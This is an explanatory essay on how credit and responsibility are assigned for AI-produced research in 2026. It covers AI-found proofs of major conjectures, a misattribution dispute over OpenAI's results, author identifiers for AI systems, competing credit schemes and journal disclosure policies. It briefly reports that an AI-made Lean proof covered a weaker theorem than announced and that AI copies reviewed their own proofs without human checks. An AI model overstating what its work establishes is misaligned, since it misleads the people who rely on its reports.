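Objections about attribution arrived within days. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the new bound on packing spheres in high dimensions depends on an argument that Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, had published with a collaborator in 2016. OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller called the pattern systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was less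 critical of another result, the one built from ideas in the 2016 and 2019 papers. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's "big PR machine" for an announcement claiming that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

OpenAI responded quickly, changing the wording of the announcement and promising small updates to the paper. A spokesperson told the magazine that the company was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. The company had promised to take responsibility for correctness, which Lean had already largely verified, but the complaints were about something Lean cannot check.

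### The Riemann hypothesis and VP versus VNP

Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 in a signed note on his website. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof," he wrote, and then described who did what.

In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge recalls steering the work towards combining two ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and then finding the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof builds on a method for a neighbouring problem, which uses the fact that a root of an equation can occur several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so the proof imitates repeated roots with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Alpöge gives the example that Claude suggested making this chain √X links long for a sum of length X. He expected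 this detail alone to astonish other mathematicians.

His account gives himself the early direction and Claude most of the finish. Writers who reported it divided the credit in quite different ways:

- Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, treats Alpöge as the solver and Claude as his tool.
- MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) has a headline with no person in it.
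- Mowshowitz names both in his title, with Claude first.
- Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the proof to the models, under a dismissive nickname for them that he means as a joke.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which has a million dollars to award, credits Alpöge only with the announcement.

Alpöge can explain the strategy, but nobody can personally vouch for 17 million lines of code, so readers have to rely on the Lean check. Aaronson noted that, up to then, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof, while several results without one had failed.

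Three days later Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. A fairly short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the determinant. The theorem implies that, over ordinary numbers, the length of any such sequence for the permanent must grow faster than every polynomial in the size of the table. OpenAI published its proof about four hours after Anthropic, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). The two proofs use similar techniques, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, and Anthropic's gives a slightly stronger bound.

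Anthropic's 70-page paper claiming a proof of VP ≠ VNP lists Claude as its only author. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal research model found the proof, wrote the paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. Anthropic states in the repository that no human mathematician has checked the proof. Lean confirms the reasoning, but only AI readers have checked whether the statement in the code matches the one in the paper. Anthropic also states that it does not maintain the repository or accept contributions to it.

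Anthropic had used the same method in October, when both companies disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain puzzles. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), instances of the models that wrote Anthropic's Lean proof also reviewed it. In August the company had still involved its own mathematicians. According to Anthropic, when an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis led to a lesser result, Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate it, and Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the work.

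On the same day as the two VP ≠ VNP proofs, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper and made the opposite choice, signing it as its authors. It presents an algorithm for finding the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points in a network. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the network's size and doesn't use randomness. The problem had been open for decades. The three write that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas with minimal human intellectual intervention, and that they then verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

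### Two ways a byline can mislead

The table compares what a reader would find on each piece of work.

| Work | Name on it | Where the AI's part appears | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist's workshop paper | None made public | Sakana's account of the experiment | Nobody needed to, after the withdrawal |
| Agents4Science papers | AI first, then any people | Byline and checklist | The human co-authors |
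| Rachel So's papers | An invented scholar | A statement in each paper | No named person |
| OpenAI's ten results | No individual | The company's announcement | OpenAI, for correctness |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, on the announcement | His note | Alpöge, with Lean covering the logic |
| Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP paper | Claude | Byline and repository | Anthropic, without naming anyone |
| Network algorithm | Khanna, Putterman and Song | The paper itself | The three authors |

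Putting a human name on an argument that a machine produced misrepresents how the argument came about. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote in their paper that they did not find the algorithm's main ideas, but citations of the paper will not include that disclosure. In five years a textbook may well attribute the algorithm to them. The extreme case is a name used without permission. The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis found an AI-generated article published under his name without his knowledge.

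Leaving out human names avoids that error but may leave nobody to answer for the work. Suppose a complexity theorist found that the Lean version of Anthropic's theorem was subtly weaker than the one in the paper. This is plausible, since Novaknown reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Exponential Time Hypothesis covers a weaker theorem than the company announced. She would find that nobody maintains the repository and that the AI listed as author cannot reply to a letter. She could publish her own correction, but readers of the original might never see it.

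Rachel So's papers contained both errors. The name looked like a person's, so readers could reasonably assume that someone by that name was responsible for the work, but no such person existed.

The first error is much easier to repair, because a plain sentence near the top of a paper can tell readers that an AI system found the argument. Such a sentence can't replace an author who takes responsibility for the paper. The absence of such an author may do little harm for a machine-checked theorem, but it could leave doctors relying on a false drug trial that nobody felt obliged to withdraw. So when an AI system has done most of the work, the safer arrangement is the one Khanna, Putterman and Song chose, which is to name people as authors and state prominently what they did not do.

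That arrangement stretches the meaning of authorship. Under ACM's criteria, an author must have made substantial intellectual contributions, and people who only check a proof may not qualify. A paper could instead name someone as responsible for it without calling that person an author. Journals do not generally offer such a role, but a company publishing on its own website could create one by adding a line to the paper.

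### Responsibility without credit

OpenAI came close to doing that in August, though its statement could have been either an honest description or a clever manoeuvre. In his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, Michael Harris quotes a private message from one of the Leiden Declaration's drafters, who found it "extremely political" for OpenAI's staff to take "all responsibility and no credit".

OpenAI's staff gave up personal credit, but the company did not. It benefits if the world credits Astra, which it sells, with ten theorems, so it lost nothing by its modesty and advertised its product. It also stated its position immediately after expressing "deep respect" for the signers of the Leiden Declaration, which holds that credit belongs to humans. Harris ran the text through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It flagged the sentence rejecting human authorship as machine-written and the respectful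 one as human. Harris says he has no opinion on the program's reliability, so the result is not very informative. A commenter on his post pointed out that people can respect a position and still disagree with it.

However, a statement can suit the company that makes it and still be true. Harris himself describes the Declaration's clause on authorship as a political statement, so being political is not enough to discredit OpenAI's position. Khanna, Putterman and Song credited the AI with their main ideas even more bluntly than OpenAI did, although they had no model to sell and lost some recognition by doing so. If their description is honest, the same kind of description isn't a manoeuvre just because a company makes it.

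Another commenter objects to separating credit from blame. He thinks credit for a publication's merits should go to whoever will take the blame for its faults, so a company that wants the credit should accept the blame. The rule is attractive because people are careful when they have something to lose. But many institutions separate the two without trouble. A newspaper's editor answers for articles she didn't write, and nobody thinks she should therefore receive the reporter's prize. The person who answers for the work needs enough control to check it and enough at stake to bother.

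OpenAI's version fails for a more specific reason. The company held that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced, and a full account of the sphere-packing proof would have included Miller's 2016 argument. By that standard, OpenAI misattributed part of the result by giving the machine credit that belonged partly to two people.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the claim that the system generated everything else. In comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, Senén Barro Ameneiro, who directs an AI research centre in Santiago de Compostela, said he was not aware that OpenAI had published its prompts. He added that the company had reported its successes but not its failed attempts, the time people spent on them or the cost. These omissions don't cast doubt on the theorems, but they matter for attribution,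 because answering a bare question is different from answering the tenth version of a question from a mathematician who has learned from nine failures. OpenAI did release the model's narration of its thinking, which helps with the mathematics but may reveal little about what the staff did beforehand.

The responsibility OpenAI accepted was also too narrow. ICMJE expects authors to answer for a work's integrity as well as its accuracy, but the company promised only correctness. It also didn't name an individual. A mathematician with a reputation in the field would have a more lasting reason than a company to care about an obscure lemma in 2030.

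The separation is therefore defensible despite the criticism, but OpenAI's use of it is only partly so. Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP paper goes further in the same direction and is harder to defend. It openly credits Claude and admirably states what nobody has checked, but Anthropic offers readers even less assurance than OpenAI, which promised to stand behind its result.

### Identifiers for AI scientists

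Some researchers want databases to show that an AI system wrote a paper without deciding whether the system deserves to be called an author. Human researchers can already register for an ORCID, a 16-digit number that links them to their publications and employers and distinguishes them from others with the same name. More than 25 million ORCIDs exist. In *AICID*, Vidal and Monperrus (2026) propose an equivalent for AI systems, the AI Contributor Identifier, and they have built a prototype.

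The proposal has five requirements. Every AICID must link to at least one human ORCID, whose owner has logged in to authorise it. Each AICID must belong to a single AI system and persist over time. The record must give the model and its version, the human operator and the date of creation. Publishers must be able to include the identifier in the data that indexes and search engines read, so that a database can flag or filter AI-written papers automatically. The registry must be public. A non-profit organisation funded by membership fees, like ORCID, would run it so that no publisher or AI company could control it.

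Vidal and Monperrus take no position on whether AI systems should be authors. They argue that journals need the AICID whichever rule they adopt, because submission systems currently cannot distinguish an AI author from a human one by name. Their earlier experiment supports this. If Rachel So had carried an AICID that *PeerJ Computer Science* could look up automatically, the editor would have known she was an AI before inviting her, and would have known which person to write to. The link to an ORCID would also have forced Anthropic to attach a person's name to its VP ≠ VNP paper.

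The identifier gives much less information about who did what. It would show that Alpöge's proof involved Claude, which his note already made clear, but not that he had the early idea and Claude the late one. It is also unclear what counts as a "single AI system". Rachel So's papers, for example, came first from a literature-search program and later from an agent built on a different model. Vidal and Monperrus let the operator decide when a new model needs a new identifier, so two operators with identical systems could keep different records.

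The identifier could also reintroduce credit for AI systems. The prototype gives each system a public profile page, which would list its papers, datasets and software, much as universities count a researcher's output. A company could easily use a long list as an advertisement, although databases could prevent some of this by leaving AI systems out of author rankings.

The greater difficulty is that the scheme depends on honesty. Vidal and Monperrus suggest that publishers could use a declared AICID to reject or redirect AI-written manuscripts. Most journals would reject them, so a person who registered the AI system would lose a publication they could probably get by deleting its name and signing the paper alone. The identifier would work better at venues that welcome such papers, such as aiXiv, a preprint server for AI-generated research, which could require it for submission. Monperrus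 and colleagues recommend separate venues of this kind and stricter checks that every ORCID holder is a real person.

Even if a model is registered honestly, its human operator may not be able to answer for the work. If one OpenAI employee had registered the company's model under their own ORCID, that person would now have to answer for more than 700 manuscripts.

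## How much credit the human user has earned

An identifier such as the AICID could show who ran an AI system, but not how much credit that person deserves for the result. Typing one sentence into a chatbot and posting the answer earns very little credit. Someone who spends a year choosing what to ask, discarding bad answers and explaining the good one has done far more, and many researchers now work somewhere between the two. Four proposals for judging the user's share of the credit give noticeably different answers, which are easiest to compare by applying all four to a single paper.

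### Maya's paper

Suppose a mathematician named Maya notices that two unrelated theorems about networks produce the same bound. She suspects that one general theorem explains both, but she cannot prove it. A model that anyone can use finds a proof in an afternoon. Maya spends three weeks checking the 40-page proof and finds a gap, which the model fills once she points it out. She then rewrites the argument in 15 pages that make clear which property of the networks matters. She is the only author, and she states in the paper that the model found the proof.

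Many journals would ask her to describe her part using CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which has 14 roles: conceptualization, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources, data curation, writing the original draft, reviewing and editing, visualization, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. *CRediT, ICMJE, and the authorship landscape* explains that one person can hold several roles, and that authors can mark each as "lead", "equal" or "supporting". According to *Who Did What?*, a guide from the editing company Scribendi, CRediT became a formal standard in 2022 and is meant to reduce honorary authorship, where people get a byline without contributing, and ghost authorship, where the people who did the writing aren't named. UKSG's *Why it’s important to know who did what in a research paper* reports that IOP Publishing has recently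 adopted CRediT for all the journals it owns.

Maya can claim conceptualization, validation, and reviewing and editing. The proof is the most important step in the paper, but it has no good place on the CRediT form, because "formal analysis" and "investigation" mostly describe work with data and only people can hold a role. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) proposes an extension, CRediT-AIR, that would report how much an AI system did, and how autonomously, next to the human roles. The paper credits ChatGPT with the suggestion that led to the extension. A related scheme, GAIDeT, focuses on which tasks researchers delegate to AI and how much oversight those tasks need.

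Either form would record that Maya conceived the question, but not whether it was a good one. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Publication* that "conceptualization" covers both an idea that overturns a field's assumptions and a conventional question that an AI system would have reached by itself.

Percentages don't settle how much credit the user has earned. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI in information theory, describes a mathematician whose reformulation of a problem lets an AI system prove a lemma, which the mathematician then uses to finish the proof. Because the steps depend on one another, "60% human" has no stable meaning unless the researchers specify what they are measuring. The Shapley value can divide credit for work like this, but only if people know what each party could have done alone.

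### Guo's subtraction rule

Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026) that anyone judging a paper as a human contribution should subtract every component that standard AI tools can reproduce, "even if a human happened to perform that component manually". The human gets credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or reformulation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics. Guo would also give a little extra credit for a clear account of failed attempts, repairs and tool use.

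Guo compares AI to high-speed rail, which carries mathematicians much farther with less effort but doesn't choose the destination or bring them to the station. He also thinks definitions, simplifications and explanations can be worth more than the solution to a problem someone else posed.

Under this rule Maya gets credit for her question and none for the proof. She may also lose most of the credit for her three weeks of work. Guo lists seven things that AI tools already do well, including checking medium-length arguments, formal verification, and reorganising a text with its missing steps filled in. Careful checking and a tidy rewrite therefore earn her little. Picking out the property that makes the proof work might count as a structural explanation, which Guo values highly, unless the model would have named the same property when asked. An evaluator could test this by giving the model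 the 40 pages and asking it which property makes the proof work.

### Could an AI pipeline have done it?

Lu and colleagues also compare human work with what AI can do, but they grade the paper as a whole, against an AI pipeline that can take a project from reading the literature to a finished manuscript. Reviewers would first judge the paper's quality as they do now, regardless of who or what produced it. They would then ask three questions. Could the best pipeline available at the time of submission have generated this contribution from the earlier literature? Did finding the research question take expert judgement, or would a systematic reading of the literature have been enough? Does the interpretation go beyond what a pipeline would write?

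The answers lead to one of three grades:

- **Category A:** the best available pipeline could have formulated the problem.
- **Category B:** the work needed a human contribution at identifiable stages that pipelines handle poorly.
- **Category C:** the formulation needed a leap that pipelines cannot yet make reliably, in which somebody treats an anomaly as a clue and proposes an explanation that contradicts the field's consensus.

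One of the paper's examples comes from psychology. If a pipeline finds that the link between social media use and depression is weaker among teenagers in some cultures than in an American sample, reporting that difference is Category A work. Recognising that some of those teenagers may be reluctant to admit symptoms on a questionnaire is Category B. For Category C, the paper cites Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. People paid less to praise a tedious task came to view it more favourably, which didn't fit the idea that rewards shape attitudes, and Festinger built his theory on this discrepancy.

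The grades describe the kind of thinking a paper required, and a Category A paper, such as a large replication study, can be extremely valuable. Each grade applies to the whole paper, so co-authors divide the credit as usual.

Maya's paper would probably be Category B, because she noticed a coincidence that took some expertise to find suspicious. It contradicts no consensus, so it doesn't seem to qualify for Category C, although Lu and colleagues want reviewers who are unsure between B and C to choose C, because they think overlooking original work is worse than overrating a machine's. If Maya had taken the same question from a published list of open problems, her paper would drop to Category A, even with the same proof and the same three weeks of checking. Clear writing and thorough citations can't raise the grade, since pipelines are good at both. Her explanation of why the theorem holds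 might raise it, if reviewers thought it went beyond what a pipeline would have written.

The scheme has gaps. Category A asks what a pipeline could do "given the problem statement", but the problem statement is what reviewers are supposed to grade. The paper also concedes that people can recognise its examples of Category C only in retrospect, even though reviewers have to assign the grade at submission. One of those examples credits Otto Warburg with seeing that the unusual metabolism of cancer cells helps them grow. Warburg attributed that metabolism to defective mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce most of its energy, and later researchers proposed the explanation that the paper credits to him. If a paper about credit can misattribute a famous idea, reviewers will find it difficult to judge a new one within a few weeks.

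Lu and colleagues have so far tried the scheme only on two submissions that they made up. One, a fully automated survey, passed the quality check and received an A. The other project started from a question that its author had sketched in a workshop abstract. That project's grade depended entirely on how original the question was, and the date of the abstract had no effect.

### Four levels of AI contribution

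In *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi classifies the AI system's role and uses that role to determine how a paper should report the system.

| Level | Autonomy | What the AI contributes | How the paper credits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | None | Carries out computations that people specify | A citation or a mention in the methods section |
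| 2. Assistant | Low; it suggests and a person decides | Generates or filters candidates | An acknowledgement with details of the model |
| 3. Collaborator | Medium; a person validates its work | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments | A structured statement of the AI's contribution |
| 4. Autonomous discoverer | High; it does the research from start to finish | The core findings | A mandatory section on the AI, plus a statement of who is accountable |

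Caparelli Piochi considers the step from assistant to collaborator the important one. From level 3 up, a paper must identify the AI system, its role, its known limitations and how people validated its output, and named individuals must take responsibility for specific parts of the work.

Maya's paper falls between levels 3 and 4. The core finding came from the model, as at level 4, but the paper is level 3 by autonomy because Maya supplied the question and checked the answer, so the model didn't do the research from start to finish. Caparelli Piochi expects autonomy, intellectual contribution and the opacity of the AI's reasoning to increase together, but in mathematics they often don't. A model can supply the whole argument in answer to someone else's question, and anyone can then read that argument.

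The levels determine how much Maya must disclose, but they hardly affect how much credit she receives. She is the author at every level, whether the model did a calculation or the entire project. Caparelli Piochi defends this by imagining an AI discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize and arguing that the humans would be its authors, just as prizes for a measurement go to the scientists who built the telescope, not to the telescope. The comparison works for Ross King and his robot Adam, but it gives Maya no claim to credit, because she didn't build the model. Taken literally, it would give the prize to the company that did.

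The paper deals more convincingly with findings that nobody can explain. Authors can't answer for reasoning they can't follow, so Caparelli Piochi holds them responsible for the checks they designed and carried out, being honest about the limits of those checks, and deciding to publish anyway. Under that standard, a researcher who checks AI output badly has failed at her own job and can't blame the model.

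### What caused the discovery

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* would credit an AI system with a discovery if the system supplied the hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof, and the interpretation, and if the discovery would probably not have happened without it. King wrote this test for machines, but it can also apply to Maya.

The model found the decisive proof, but it fails the test because it didn't think of the general theorem and Maya worked out why the theorem holds. Maya fails too, because she supplied the question and the interpretation but not the proof. Under a strict reading of the test, whenever two parties each do an essential part, as in most collaborations, nobody gets substantive credit.

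The condition about what would have happened otherwise is more useful. If several other public models could have proved Maya's theorem, but nobody else would have asked the question for years, Maya has the stronger claim to credit, even though the proof was the harder step.

Besides using the test, King wants papers for now to give an AI system a permanent, citable entry in the record of contributors, to quantify how much it did and how much initiative it showed, and to name humans who vouch for the work. The objection to percentages also applies to these measures, but a journal could describe initiative in words, for example by stating whether the model proposed a step or carried it out on request.

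### Where the verdicts differ

| | Maya's question | The model's proof | Her checking and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guo** | Earns credit | Earns her nothing | Earns credit only for what a standard tool could not do |
| **Lu and colleagues** | Largely decides the grade, probably B | Has no effect on the grade | Can raise the grade only through a new interpretation |
| **Caparelli Piochi** | Keeps the model below level 4 | Puts the model at level 3 or above | Is part of her duty as author |
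| **King** | Counts in her favour | Counts in the model's favour | Counts in her favour if it gives the central interpretation |

None of the schemes gives Maya credit for the proof, and none makes the model an author. They disagree most about her three weeks of checking and rewriting. Cainelli and colleagues want mathematicians to value choosing questions and explaining answers more than they do now. Guo's rule and the pipeline grades reward the choice of question but give little credit for an explanation a chatbot could have written. Readers who learn the theorem from Maya's 15 pages benefit equally whether or not a chatbot could have written them. If the aim is to get people to explain AI proofs, there's a good case for rewarding a useful explanation even when a machine could have produced it, as long as no machine had.

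The schemes also suit different purposes. A reader who wants to know where the proof came from needs something like Caparelli Piochi's levels or an extended CRediT. A hiring committee wants to know what Maya can do that a cheaper applicant with the same chatbot cannot. Guo's rule comes closest to showing that, so its weaknesses matter most.

### A standard that moves with each model

AI tools improve every few months, and Guo's principles do not specify which date's tools count as "standard". A doctoral student might start a proof in 2024 and submit it in late 2026, when a public model can find it in an afternoon. If evaluators judge the proof against the tools available when she submits it, she will get almost no credit for two years of work. If they use the tools of 2036, hardly any paper from this decade will get much credit.

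Lu and colleagues solve the second problem by fixing each grade at the time of submission. They want each field to run the best available pipelines on agreed problems, perhaps every three months, and archive the results, so anyone can later check what AI could do when a paper was submitted. But this doesn't help the student, whose work was original when she did it. It would be fairer to judge each step by the tools that existed when she did it, although she would need dated records to prove when that was.

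The word "reproduce" also needs a definition. A model given the exact statement of a theorem and told it has been proved has a much easier task than the person who first wondered whether it was true. Models released after the paper may also have been trained on it. A fair test would give the model only what the researcher had at the start, which in Maya's case was two theorems and a suspicion.

Guo's list of creditable contributions will also shrink as tools improve. Lu and colleagues imagined an automated submission that began with a pipeline reading 50 papers, finding gaps, ranking possible questions and choosing one. Once standard tools can choose problems well, people will no longer get credit for that under Guo's rule, and in the end a person might get credit only for taking responsibility. Lu and colleagues accept the equivalent result for their own scheme, in which every paper would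 eventually receive the same grade.

### Work done by hand

Guo gives no credit for a proof found without AI if a standard tool could have found it. This seems harsh, but he argues that nobody can reliably tell from the prose whether an author used AI, so he applies the same baseline to every paper. If journals gave extra credit for working by hand, dishonest authors would claim to have done so, and honest AI users would lose out.

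Some mathematicians deliberately avoid AI. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) asks whether their "AI vegan" papers are a good use of money and effort if AI does certain tasks better and helps people understand the results. It still sees value in keeping human intellectual traditions alive so that one generation can pass its knowledge to the next. Collas, who regards human understanding as the real product of mathematics, has a stronger reason to object to Guo's rule, because it starts from what a machine could output rather than what the mathematician learned.

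King describes a more concrete harm. Junior scientists develop judgement by doing routine tasks, and a researcher who has never analysed raw data may not notice when an automated analysis is misleading. If routine work earns no credit, students have a good reason to skip it, even though they will later have to check automated analyses.

Guo's rule applies only to evaluating a paper as a research contribution, so universities can still reward learning in other ways. Examiners already mark students on exercises with known answers. The rule is therefore a reasonable way to judge what a paper adds but a poor way to measure its author's ability. A mathematician who finds a proof by hand shows that they can find proofs, even if a chatbot can find the same one, and a committee can test that ability in an interview.

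### Who can afford which tools

The results a tool can reproduce depend partly on the budget. Suppose, for illustration, that a model proves a certain theorem in 5% of its attempts, each attempt costs $50, and Lean can check each proof automatically. Five attempts cost $250 and succeed about 23% of the time. Sixty attempts cost $3,000 and succeed about 95% of the time. A well-funded department would call the theorem reproducible, but a mathematician paying out of her own pocket might not.

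Guo's word "standard" gives her some protection, since it seems to exclude private models like the one OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes. The pipeline scheme sets a tougher comparison by using the best available system. It also asks companies to disclose when their internal systems are much stronger than the ones they enter in the benchmark.

Under Guo's rule, people who lack the tools still get less credit. Suppose each paper takes 400 hours of original thinking and 600 hours of routine work. In 2,000 hours, a researcher without AI writes two papers, and one whose tools do all the routine work writes five. The rule counts only the original thinking, so the second researcher still gets two and a half times as much credit. The ratio would be the same if papers received full credit, so the rule doesn't create the inequality. Removing the inequality would mean giving people credit for routine work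 done by hand, which would bring back the problem of false claims.

Cheaper tools will help, though perhaps less than expected. Lu and colleagues note that pipelines are getting cheaper, but the skill needed to direct them remains scarce. A researcher who knows tropical diseases well but is bad at managing AI agents could lose credit to someone with the opposite strengths. Models also work better in English than in most other languages. Lu and colleagues admit that a grading system can't fix either problem and suggest that universities provide training.

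### Credit and blame for the same blog post

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), a group of ethicists led by Sebastian Porsdam Mann and Brian Earp argued that people deserve blame for a bad outcome if they were merely reckless or careless, but deserve credit for a good one only if they put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice. On this view, people who use AI should get less credit because they need less effort and talent, but the same blame because AI doesn't make carelessness any more excusable. The group feared an "achievement gap", in which useful things get made and nobody can claim them as an achievement.

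Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) then tested part of this in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Each participant read one version of a story in which Robin skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin had written the post by hand using information from the internet, generated it with a standard chatbot, or generated it with a model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

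The table shows how far the average rating moved when Robin used AI instead of writing by hand. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| | Credit, standard chatbot | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard chatbot | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

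Using a standard chatbot reduced Robin's credit in all three countries and did not significantly reduce Robin's blame in any of them. In Britain it even increased the blame. This comparison excludes Singapore because a programming error spoiled the version without AI there, but Singaporeans also gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than the standard one.

Robin received more blame than credit in every version of the story, including the one without AI. So people give more blame for bad posts than credit for good ones whatever the method, and AI lowers the credit. Earp and colleagues warn that ratings of credit and blame may not be comparable, since participants gave them on separate scales.

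Users of the personalised model got almost as much credit as people who wrote by hand, and the small differences could be due to chance. Participants explained this by saying that the post drew on Robin's own earlier work. In two British studies with 774 participants, *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* similarly found that people gave artists more credit for identical paintings if they believed that the AI had learned from the artist's own work.

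These reactions conflict with Guo's rule. Participants gave Robin 12 to 25 points more for writing a post by hand, though the chatbot's was just as useful. Guo would subtract the same amount from the credit for both posts. The public seems to reward effort, whereas Guo rewards what only a person could have supplied. Neither view is a mistake, but a mathematician who gave up AI to earn colleagues' admiration would be disappointed if they all followed Guo's rule.

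We can't conclude much about Maya from the experiment. Robin barely read the post, so participants had good reason to call Robin careless, whereas Maya checked every page. The participants were also members of the public judging a blog post, rather than referees judging a theorem, and the data date from the summer of 2023, when many people had hardly used a chatbot. It would be easy to rerun the study with a user who checks the output thoroughly, to see whether checking earns back the lost credit.

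### Judging your own share

Most schemes for reporting AI's contribution rely on users' own accounts, and people tend to judge themselves generously. For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), researchers held a competition in which some of the 432 participants made pictures with AI and others judged them. Participants rated their own pictures higher for quality, creativity and effort, particularly when money depended on the ratings. They most often named the AI's users as the authors, along with the artists whose work was used to train the model.

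Users may also overlook some of what the AI did. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes research by Kim and colleagues that traced influence through conversations between people and AI systems. The AI had limited influence on the overall direction but more on the detailed requirements and small decisions, and users didn't always notice. Maya could believe that she had found the crucial property herself even though the model had hinted at it on page 12. A full log would include the hint, but somebody would still have to decide how much it should reduce her credit.

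After Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,000, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) found in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* that describing an AI system as a tool or as an agent changes how human-like people think it is, and therefore who they think deserves credit. Caparelli Piochi's levels use "tool" and "collaborator" as official labels. A journal that printed these labels at the top of a paper would influence how readers judged the author before they had read what she did.

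## Declaring AI use and tracing the sources of AI output

To label an AI system a tool or a collaborator, a journal needs to know what the system did, and it usually has to take the author's word for that. Fair credit also depends on whose earlier work the system used, which even the author may not know. Journals ask authors to disclose in the paper which AI tools they used and for what, but they have no comparable routine for finding people whose ideas reached the paper through a model.

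### What the rules ask for

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classifies 5,114 leading journals by their AI policies in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could find, 27 banned AI use, and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

The rules differ much more on which uses are acceptable or must be declared. Of the 100 journals covered in *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals*, 84 mention AI and 79 require disclosure. Of those 84, 22 allow authors to generate content with AI, 38 prohibit it and 24 don't address it. According to *Disclosure is not documentation*, some publishers treat routine copyediting differently from more substantial help.

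Disclosure rules at computer science conferences are no clearer. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found that 35 of 65 leading conferences had a disclosure policy, and that 21 of those relied on ACM's. ACM requires authors to fully disclose AI-created content and advises them to disclose when unsure. Each of the field's four main societies has revised its rules one to four times since 2023, mostly in small ways, but none specifies which details a disclosure statement must contain.

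Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing for readability came near the bottom. Authors mostly declare the uses that readers care least about. Of the disclosure statements in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, 96.5% mentioned editing and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Editing is far more common than generating synthetic data, so the difference doesn't prove that authors hid anything.

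One AI-use statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions by unrelated authors. It was thorough and accepted full responsibility for the content. In the survey, 71% of participants wanted to see that acceptance, but only 23% of ICLR statements included it. A program that detects AI writing flagged the statement as AI-generated. Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend a standard template, which could easily lead to more copied statements, though theirs at least requires authors to name the tasks they used AI for and describe how they checked the results.

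### De Bie's week of emails

arXiv has no form that asks about AI, so the AI statements in mathematics papers there are mostly voluntary. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes opening every new submission in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September 2026, the week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. He then wrote to all the authors, about 300 people across 152 papers, and asked them to add a statement or improve the one they had.

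| What the paper stated | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

The results for the two fields were almost identical. More than a third of the papers declared AI help with the mathematics, while 14.1% of all mathematics submissions in August declared a substantive AI contribution. The two counts used different methods and covered different fields, so the gap doesn't measure a month's growth.

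Most of the uncertainty comes from the 85 papers with no statement about AI use. The true share is 35% if none of their authors used AI for the mathematics and 91% if all of them did. De Bie therefore asks authors who used no AI to say so explicitly. Only six papers did, and he reports that some authors needed convincing.

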